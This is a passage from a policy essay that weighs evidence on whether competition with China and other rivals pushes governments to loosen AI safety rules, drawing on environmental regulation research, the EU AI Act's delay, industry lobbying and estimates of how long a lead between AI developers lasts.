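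An average across all states could hide a race among the most vulnerable. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky compared states by economic size, economic growth, how easily their industries could move away, and how much those industries polluted. He found modest evidence that states with small economies reacted more to their competitors. The other three factors explained little.

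Some studies support the theory. Konisky describes earlier work by Neal Woods on mine safety, in which states relaxed enforcement when theirs was stricter than their competitors' but didn't tighten it when theirs was laxer. Woods (2021) found in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* that competition with neighbours and with a wider group of economic peers helped spread "no more stringent" laws, which forbid a state's environmental agencies to go beyond the federal minimum. These laws are a useful parallel for AI because they prevent future rules instead of repealing old ones, which a study of enforcement alone could miss.

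### Why car standards rose

The political scientist David Vogel described an opposite process, the "California effect". California has a large car market and set strict limits on exhaust. Manufacturers that wanted to sell there had to develop cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they pressed other governments to adopt similar limits, so that competitors couldn't undercut them with cheaper, dirtier cars.

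Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, found that this process had spread well beyond rich countries. By 1976, only the United States and Japan had comprehensive standards for car emissions, but by 2009, 67 countries had them, including 36 developing ones. Firms that already had the technology lobbied China to adopt European standards, and it did so in 2000 despite strong opposition from some domestic manufacturers. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars to markets with strict standards tend to have stricter domestic standards.

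California's own influence may have been narrower than the term "California effect" implies. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined industry spending on reducing all kinds of pollution in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role.

Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* has the broadest count, covering 17 environmental policies in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter and 53 made them looser. Sixteen of the 53 only reflected a new way of testing cars. The count treats a country's first standard as a tightening, however weak. Competition could also have kept standards from rising further.

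### Products, processes and AI

The type of rule helps explain why some standards rise. Product standards, such as limits on car exhaust, apply to every product sold in a market, wherever it was made, while process standards, such as limits on factory emissions, burden only local producers. According to Holzinger and Sommerer, researchers widely expect process standards to fall to the lowest common level, while product standards can rise if countries are allowed to turn away goods that don't meet them.

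A duty to test every AI model sold in the European Union is a product standard. American, Chinese and European developers must all meet it, and a company that has already built the tests has some reason to want other countries to require them of its competitors. Siting rules are process standards, because they raise the cost of data centres only in the country that imposes them. This is another reason to expect rivalry to put more pressure on siting rules than on model rules.

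The comparison with cars fails when countries are competing for military power. California could keep dirty cars off its market, but no American law can stop China's army from using an untested model. A government that fears defeat may also relax its safety rules further than one that fears losing a factory. None of these environmental studies measured that kind of fear.

### Experiments on the race argument

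There is little experimental evidence on whether describing AI as a race makes people want looser rules. The closest large experiment tested whether this description gets politicians' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

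One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition, according to The Living Library. The researchers measured engagement by counting the offices that clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34%, and expert information raised it by 28%. Emails about competition and emails about ethics were about equally effective.

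So competition didn't interest these legislators more than other subjects did, at least in late 2021. The experiment didn't test how they would vote, and a legislator who worries about China may want export controls or more spending instead of looser rules.

People in the leading AI countries also show little sign of opposing rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. Countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of rivalry, but politicians who cite competition with China as a reason to loosen AI rules can't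 assume that voters asked for this.

### How often politicians use it

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted three ways of discussing AI in American messages and news from 2017 to 2019. A single message could use more than one.

| | Ethics | Innovation | International competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress (1,477) | 28% | 28% | 13% |
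| Tweets by the public (4.9 million) | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| *New York Times* articles (5,773) | 68% | 90% | 69% |

Members of Congress mentioned ethics more than twice as often as competition. The newspaper's figures are higher partly because an article can cover several themes. These counts end three years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how common the race argument has become since.

Most of the evidence for later years is quotations. Abiri quotes responses from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon to the White House's 2025 request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, so these quotations show that prominent companies used the argument, but not how common it was or whether it changed the plan.

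A count of mentions could also mislead. A week after Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, his adviser David Sacks wrote on X that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to do so. Anyone counting mentions would link the Chinese model to the repeal, although Trump had promised it long before R1 came out.

### What 272 experts can tell us

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three.

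One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states rush to gain an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Experts estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, it had a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If they made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce risks, the estimate fell to about 7%.

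This is good evidence that many specialists take racing seriously and think people can do something about it, but it doesn't show that rivalry changes laws. The definition of racing covers competition between companies as well as between countries, and the experts estimated the harm from hasty releases, not the chance that a legislature repeals a rule. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition tempts developers to push for weaker regulation, but they cite other research for this. The study also doesn't define "pragmatic" efforts, so the fall to 7% isn't evidence for any particular law.

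The percentages may be too high, because experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew well, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

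### The European Union's delay

The European Union has also paired large computing plans with looser rules. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still compete with the United States and China. Two months later the Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 advanced AI chips each in its AI Continent Action Plan. The Commission also asked companies how to make the AI Act easier to comply with, especially for smaller firms.

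The Act's duties on high-risk AI cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

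When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said it was needed because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and some member countries had not yet appointed regulators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also said that rigid rules were holding back European companies, particularly start-ups.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay only for the high-risk rules.

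European leaders openly said they feared falling behind the United States and China, and that fear was part of the background to the delay. But the unfinished standards would have caused trouble even without foreign rivals, and the Commission did not cite any particular foreign supercomputer in its case. As in Colorado, the race argument also poorly explains which rules were loosened, because the EU delayed duties on uses such as hiring and kept those on the most capable models.

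The EU also faced pressure from an ally. At the same Paris summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. If such warnings influenced the EU, American persuasion or threats loosened European rules, which is a different process from a government loosening its own rules out of fear of a competitor's supercomputer.

### The case for looser rules

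Supporters of lighter regulation argue that the United States can't control China's pace and should therefore avoid slowing its own. Senator Ted Cruz made this case when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025. He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". The company argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden American developers and weaken national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It said policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the harm done by bad regulation.

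The argument for looser rules is strongest on three points. Fifty different sets of state rules can add cost without adding safety. An American rule doesn't slow a Chinese developer that never sells in the United States. And if a new model can find flaws in the software of banks or power companies, the country that gets it first can fix its own systems before an enemy attacks them.

Neither company asked the government to stay out entirely. OpenAI wanted it to share intelligence on threats, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz's hearing that he favoured sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". But both companies stood to gain from lighter regulation. OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue that it should be free to train models on copyrighted works, which would save it money whatever China did.

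Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that getting ahead this way makes a country safer. He thinks all three are false, though the evidence supports him best on the first.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri relies on Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models. In a ranking by user preference, the American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

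These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. Once the best models can answer nearly all the questions on an exam, their scores bunch together even if one model is much better at harder work. A gap in percentage points also doesn't measure how many months the weaker side needs to close it.

More recent estimates measure the gap in months. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the full American lead could be longer.

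Abiri explains that an advantage shrinks as researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods or release their models, and developers need less computing power each year to reach the same result. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

A defender of the race argument could accept all this and still say that the United States doesn't need a permanent lead if it can keep renewing a short one. Suppose dropping a safety test saves American developers a month. If China still took as long as before to reach each new level of ability, the American lead would grow from three months to four.

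In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have better ones to learn from sooner. For the same reason, the leader would not necessarily lose the whole month if it paused briefly. This changes if AI systems can speed up AI research so much that a small head start grows on its own. Even a month could then matter a great deal, but so could failing to test the systems doing the research.

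### What safety rules cost

Abiri's evidence that rules cost little is much weaker, because little of it concerns frontier AI:

- IBM reported that standards for tracking the origin of its data cut the time it took to clear data for use by about 60%. This was a company's own programme, not a law.
- A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time they needed for approval by 40%. Firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but the regulator chose who took part, so they may have been stronger firms to begin with.
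- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do most to help a market grow. The market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.
- The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let it charge companies fees.

The drug example shows that a well-funded regulator can work much faster than a poorly funded one, but even a faster review can delay a release. A ten-month wait would be more than three times as long as the lag Raschka estimated, although a developer could work on its next model in the meantime.

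Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs, with small banks hit hardest.

Good current figures for the cost of complying with AI rules are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the Act, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000, largely because it included setting up a full quality-control system. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and concern uses such as hiring software, so neither covers the cost of testing a frontier model.

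Paperwork is probably a minor expense for the largest developers. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Hiring 20 people to comply, at $500,000 each, would cost such a company $10 million, which is 2% of revenue at the threshold and far less at the biggest firms. If these illustrative figures are roughly right, expense is a poor reason to drop a reporting duty.

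Time matters more, as it does for data centres. China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months in 2023. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies had standard documents to file. The delays in a law's first few months may therefore be longer than the delays it causes later.

### Whether getting ahead makes a country safer

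To test the third assumption, Abiri looks at dangers over three periods: disinformation and cyberattacks within a year, biological weapons within one to three years, and AI systems beyond human control after that. The periods come from July 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the first two have already passed. Abiri argues that in each period, a country that drops its safeguards makes the danger worse for itself as well as for its rivals.

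He is persuasive about safeguards that work regardless of who built the model. If companies that make DNA to order have to check each order for dangerous sequences, they can stop a terrorist who used a Chinese model as easily as one who used an American one. Dropping that check would barely speed up AI research.

Safeguards inside American models protect less if similar Chinese models are freely available. Suppose an American law stops developers from releasing a model that can help make a virus more deadly. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable model three months later without safeguards against this use, the law has delayed access by three months. The faster AI spreads, the weaker Abiri's case for one country's rules becomes. Faster spread also makes agreements between countries and time to prepare defences more valuable.

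The same fact weakens the case for racing. If others soon have whatever the leader builds, a country that rushes out a dangerous model also helps its enemies get one sooner. Some safety rules also protect a lead. For example, a duty to guard a model's parameters against theft makes it harder for a rival to avoid the cost of training its own.

So the third assumption may hold in some cases and fail in others. A month's head start can improve security if defenders use it to repair software, but it can do damage if the developer gained that month by skipping the test that would have found the danger. An official who wants to drop a rule for security reasons would need to say which of these is more likely.

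### Whether China is racing without rules

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the idea that American industry is constrained by rules while Chinese developers do as they like. Abiri cites him on the delay to ERNIE Bot and quotes his description of China's 2023 measures as "quite heavy-handed". Some analysts in China feared that the measures would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

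This is a strong reply to the claim that only Americans face rules. It is less useful for comparing safety, because much of the burden in China comes from political censorship, which slows companies down without making their models less dangerous.

Abiri's account of China gives mixed support to the idea of a race to deregulate. He first says that Beijing cuts back restraints to compete with the United States, but then cites its binding rules as evidence that China is no "wild west". Both can be true, since the government softened a draft and still added duties.

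Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism applies better to China's rules than to its ambitions. A government can compete hard for chips and customers without dropping its safety rules. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology in April 2025 and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and the state has since expanded its computing plans.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also objects to the story's effects. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages governments to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. If American officials loosen a rule because they think China has none, Chinese officials can cite a real example when arguing to loosen their own rules.
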